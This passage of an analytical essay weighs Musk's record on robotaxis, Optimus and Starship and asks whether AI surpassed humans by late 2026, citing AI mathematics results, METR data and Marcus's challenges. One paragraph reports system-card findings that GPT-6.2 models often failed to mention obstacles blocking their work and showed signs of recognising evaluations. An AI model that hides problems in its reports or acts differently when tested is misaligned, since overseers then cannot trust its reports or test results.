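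Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis would be "very widespread" in the US by the end of 2026. Kothari put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, citing a tracker that relies on crowd-sourced and public data, and reported that the vast majority were in Texas and Florida. Tesla had started with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025, so the fleet had grown more than a hundredfold in under 18 months. Tesla had announced 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say whether these included miles with a human supervisor. Waymo, its main US rival, had passed 200 million by August. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla covered more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in the autumn, while Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally. The growth is impressive, but a fleet concentrated in two states is not "very widespread" in the US, and the four weeks left in the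 year are unlikely to change that. The fleet is also about one eight-hundredth the size of the one Musk had promised for 2020, which was a million robotaxis.

Musk hoped European regulators would approve Tesla's supervised self-driving in February 2026, but they did not. The Netherlands gave preliminary approval in April, and nearly a dozen countries followed with their own, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. EU-wide approval needs a vote by member states, which has been postponed twice, and the draft agenda allows for one on 15 December. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 of the 27 states in favour. Musk had expected China's approval at about the same time as Europe's. Tesla has offered the system in China on a limited basis since earlier in the year, and Musk now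 expects both the EU and China to approve it in December, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026).

Musk thought that Optimus would be doing more complex factory tasks by the end of 2026. Tesla was building several hundred of the robots a week by September, but *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a report that their hands broke, suppliers could not keep up and the AI did not generalise. The reported failure to generalise is the strongest evidence against the forecast, because a robot that cannot apply a skill in a new situation will struggle with complex work. The forecast is still pending, but the evidence leans against it.

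Musk's date for selling Optimus to the public, the end of 2027, has held so far. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) described late 2027 as a delay, but it matches what Musk said at Davos. There is now less time to spare, though, because he said in December that large-scale production might begin around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

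Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, is far more pessimistic about humanoids in general. He told Marcus that no deployed humanoid is "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human", and that the figure is barely rising. This is an informal judgement from someone who has built a business on other kinds of robot, and he gave no measurements. If he is right, Musk's formula of productivity per robot times the number of robots gives a much smaller total. Even at 1% of human productivity, a billion humanoids would do the work of only 10 million people.

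Starship is Musk's best chance of meeting one of these dates. He hoped to show full reusability in 2026, which requires SpaceX to recover and refly both the booster and the upper stage, known as Ship. On 14 November, SpaceX used the arms of its launch tower to catch a Ship returning from orbit, on its first attempt. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, reported that the booster on that flight came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the tower. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights and had twice reflown one.

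SpaceX has yet to fly a recovered Ship again. Musk said this one could fly within weeks (Gene, 2026, *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*), but SpaceX must first check the condition of the heat shield and engines (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). Dan Rasky, a former NASA heat-shield engineer, had called the current shield "a dead-end" for full and rapid reuse (quoted in Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). His objection is mainly about speed. SpaceX could refly a Ship after weeks of repairs and still be far from the quick turnaround Musk needs for cheap launches.

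### Whether the record carries over to AI

The best reason to give Musk's record less weight is that his missed dates were mostly for his own products, whereas AI smarter than any human could come from any company. Engineering problems at Tesla delay its robotaxis, but Anthropic, OpenAI or Google may still build such an AI if xAI gets stuck. Musk also has less reason to use an industry-wide date to hurry his own staff.

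In the Clearer Thinking figures, Musk's predictions about society, COVID, AI and "other" subjects had 2 hits in 10 (20%) combined, compared with 5 in 33 (15%) for those about Tesla, SpaceX and his other companies. Ten predictions are too few to show that he is equally overconfident outside his companies, since a fair coin would get 2 or fewer hits in about one of every 18 sets of ten. But they give no sign that he does much better there. He was overconfident even about his own factories, and he knows less about his rivals' unreleased models.

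A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The 16% figure is a poor base rate for whether the 2027 deadline will be met, mainly because tunnels, epidemics and car software are poor comparisons for AI. The sample is also small. With only 43 cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 30% even if they were all independent. People who knew nothing about AI except that Musk had made a forecast might reasonably start from 16%, but there is much better evidence, including what current models can do.

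Musk's record is more useful for deciding how far his forecast should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2027. Suppose too that Musk would make his forecast 90% of the time if that were going to happen, and 80% of the time if it were not. Hearing the forecast should then raise the person's estimate only to about 11%. It should not lower the estimate either. Musk has predicted early dates for things that came true, things that came true late and things that never happened, so another such prediction is hardly evidence in either direction.

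## Whether AI was smarter than any human by December 2026

Musk's record is weak evidence either way, so his forecast should be judged by what AI can do. By early December 2026, far more evidence of that was available than in January. Musk had also restated the forecast several times, once in terms much easier to test than those he used at Davos.

### What Musk said after Davos

On 31 January, nine days after his session with Fink, Musk posted that the world was seeing "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) reported that he was reacting to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reported that in July he declared that the singularity had arrived and pointed to recent AI results in mathematics and computer science. One such result had come days earlier, when an AI model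 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had been making such claims since 2017 and that nobody knew what "singularity" meant.

The same month, Musk told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). That means July 2031, still within the "2030 or 2031" he gave at Davos. But he had also said five years at Davos, six months earlier, so the date had slipped by another six months.

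The most useful post in the series is the one Marcus attacked, a 31 August reply to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. Its wording, "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level", is essentially the broad reading, though slightly harder to meet, since "superhuman" means better than the best person. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* listed law, accounting and customer support among the fields Musk had in mind. It took the list from a summary circulating on X, and the post as Marcus reproduced it contains no list, but "anything digital" covers those fields anyway. The post doesn't establish what Musk meant in January, but it shows that by August he was willing to defend the broad reading with the same deadline.

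Three weeks later Musk was less firm. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this conservative and said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". Mehta, in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, presented this as Musk bringing his date forward. It was earlier than his 2017 forecast that AI would outperform people at everything around 2030 to 2040. But his outer limit was a year later than at Davos, unless "all fields" includes laboratory work, which he had left out before.

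On 22 November, Musk reportedly wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He was replying to Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker professional. The wording comes from reposts such as *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), an entry on the Free Republic forum, so it is less certain than the August quotation. According to the same entry, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" that day about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. If so, he was not using "singularity" in a technical sense.

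The November post is hard to reconcile with the August one. Superintelligence in the usual sense would mean that AI was already superhuman at nearly everything digital, which Musk had expected 12 weeks earlier to take until late 2027. He may have changed his mind after AI produced some astonishing mathematics in those 12 weeks, or he may have meant something much narrower by "super intelligence". He didn't define the term, so the post isn't evidence that his forecast has come true.

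### The narrow reading

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the best-known evidence for the narrow reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement, and several independent programs accepted every step. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

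The new idea is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 20th century to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. His method builds a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point on the curve. The polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, so if each point accounts for many of them, there cannot be many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "vanishing many times over". Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry a function from one group of symmetries to another. To control a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

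*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He wrote that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a toy problem and found the right setting in which to try them on the real one. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote, with tens of contributions like the √X suggestion. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical interpretation. Because the proof was checked by computer, his motives don't affect whether it is right, but he is the only source for who did what.

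The November announcement also came much sooner than forecasters or Claude had predicted. In August, Anthropic had reported a partial result on the same problem, which Claude found while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis. A week before the November announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of them had not updated their forecasts recently. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

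A second result gives a cleaner comparison, because no human is known to have guided the AI as Alpöge did. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large tables would therefore multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 by the school method and 4 if the exponent were 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved that result independently. The November proof adds that no method can have a lower exponent.

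OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is weaker evidence. Scientific American reported that the proof solves the prize problem as written, but depends on an external force that many experts do not consider part of the real question. Credit for the proof is also disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on user data that might have included his private prompts.

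Forecasting is the other field in which AI has beaten people. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. People built the systems and wrote the questions, but the systems made the forecasts. The result of a single contest could be luck, though that is less likely when AI systems finish both first and second.

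Some mathematicians deny that the Riemann proof is the achievement it seems. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects that no mathematician can confirm the proof with full certainty and that no one understands it. The first objection is weak, because several independently written programs have checked every step, which is more scrutiny than almost any human proof gets. The second is accurate, since nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the argument from start to finish. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first gave the length of a prose version as over 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said that "we don't even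 know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go furthest and argue that a real proof has to give people insight.

If being smart includes being able to explain yourself, these critics have found a real gap. But mathematicians had spent 167 years trying to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they would have celebrated anyone who did, even if the proof was badly written. With the matrix result and the Riemann proof, AI had met the narrow reading's standard by late November 2026. On this reading, Musk's "might" for 2026 was justified, and his 2027 deadline has already been met.

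### The broad reading

One measure of progress towards the broad reading is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks.

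If that pace held until the end of 2027, the horizon would be roughly 350 hours, or about nine working weeks. A model with that horizon would be an extraordinary tool, but it would still fail half the tasks of that length, so the horizon alone would not satisfy the broad reading. If a project had five 27-hour stages, and a model had an even chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruined the project, the model would finish about one project in 32.

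People fail at long tasks too, and METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, so the 50% threshold doesn't show that AI is worse than people. The larger problem with using METR's results to judge Musk's forecast is that its tasks are largely software, the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and the people it tests are skilled but not the best in the world. Judging whether a novel is good or a merger is wise is much harder than checking whether a program runs, as Hassabis argued at Davos.

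AI's progress is uneven even in mathematics, where one recent record came from extending a human method, not replacing it. Elliptic curves are equations, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and whether ranks have any limit is still an open question, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

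Bots also look closer to human forecasters than the Metaculus Cup suggests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Pooling forecasts usually improves them, so a tie between teams doesn't show whether the best bot beat the best individual human.

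The clearest shortfall is in reliability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool substantially reduce the problem, but an excellent accountant who could not find last year's records would say so without them. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), also found more signs that Astra knew when it was being evaluated, so good test results are a less certain guide to how it behaves at work.

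Musk's forecast, read broadly, had not come true as of early December 2026. Nobody had shown that any single system met that standard, and at least one leading model had a weakness that would disqualify it.

### Marcus's ten challenges

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus set ten challenges for AI in a wager with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, which is also Musk's deadline. On 2 September 2026, before most of the results above, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero".

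| Challenge | Standing in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Probably met |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or a layperson's requests | Partly shown |
| Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and twists | Plausible, unsettled |
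| Do the same for a new novel | Plausible, unsettled |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Plausible, unsettled |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Depends on the error rate allowed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Depends on the error rate allowed |
| Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help | Not shown |
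| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |

The case for the first is strong. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof is among the hardest in the literature, so most other proofs should be easier. But one theorem alone doesn't establish that AI can handle "any" proof.

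Whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's AI generated the matrix result, which overturned what many researchers believed. The Riemann proof is a bigger achievement, but humans contributed more to it. Because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, a judge could accept either result as equivalent or insist on a discovery about the physical world.

Those millions of lines of Lean are also relevant to the coding challenge. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so they show that AI can write enormous amounts of correct code when a machine can check it. But Marcus asked for a program that does what a non-expert wanted, and a proof checker can't determine whether, for example, a shop's new booking system handles refunds the way its owner intended.

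Current models may well be good enough for the film, novel and game challenges, but a fair trial needs material released after the model was trained and judges who know that material well. The mathematics does not help with the challenges involving biographies, briefs, books or screenplays. As of December, one challenge has probably been met and a second is arguable, so "approximately zero" is out of date, but Brundage needs at least six more.

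### Whether superintelligence has arrived

People who declared the threshold crossed in 2026 often meant different thresholds. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described the singularity as the moment machines start to speed up their own development. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used the word for AI that surpasses humans. AI that is very good at coding and AI research could meet the first definition while still writing mediocre novels.

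In Coleman's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Marcus said no, noting that some employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. This bears on the broad reading, since a firm would have little reason to rehire if AI did the work better and more cheaply. He also said that people can still switch AI off. That counts against a loss of control, but a system that people can switch off could still be smarter than any human.

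The Riemann proof moved opinion toward Musk's view in November, though mostly not all the way. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, wrote that AI had overtaken humans "in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", which supports only the narrow reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the hypothesis the canary that people had named in advance. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing the proof to a company producing uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. He saw the result as a sign that something dangerous might be near, not that it had arrived. He also expected the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which matches the pattern in METR's results but leaves open how well they would work on anything else. The Association for Human Mathematics,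 which is hostile to AI companies, likewise wrote of superintelligence as something the companies "wish to build".

### A test for the end of 2027

Musk's August wording suggests a test that could settle the broad reading. Well before the deadline, organisers would publish a list of perhaps 20 kinds of digital work, including several whose quality is hard to check, such as legal argument, fiction, investigative reporting and business strategy. They would recruit the best people they could find in each. A single AI system would do the same assignments without human help, and expert judges would compare the results without knowing which work was the AI's.

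With 100 comparisons per field, the margin of error on the share AI won would be about 10 percentage points either way, so 47 wins would be consistent with a tie, but 30 would show a real weakness. If a system as good as the best people had a 5% risk of failing each field by chance, it would fail at least one of 20 fields about 64% of the time. The organisers should therefore repeat the test in any field the system fails before counting the failure.

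The final round should take place in December 2027, because a failure in the spring would leave AI companies time to fix the problem. The test would not cover all work, since nobody can score a five-year business plan by its results in a month. One confirmed failure would refute the claim that AI can do anything digital at a superhuman level. If AI won in all 20 fields, that would not prove the claim for every task, but doubters would have to name a task at which some person was still better.
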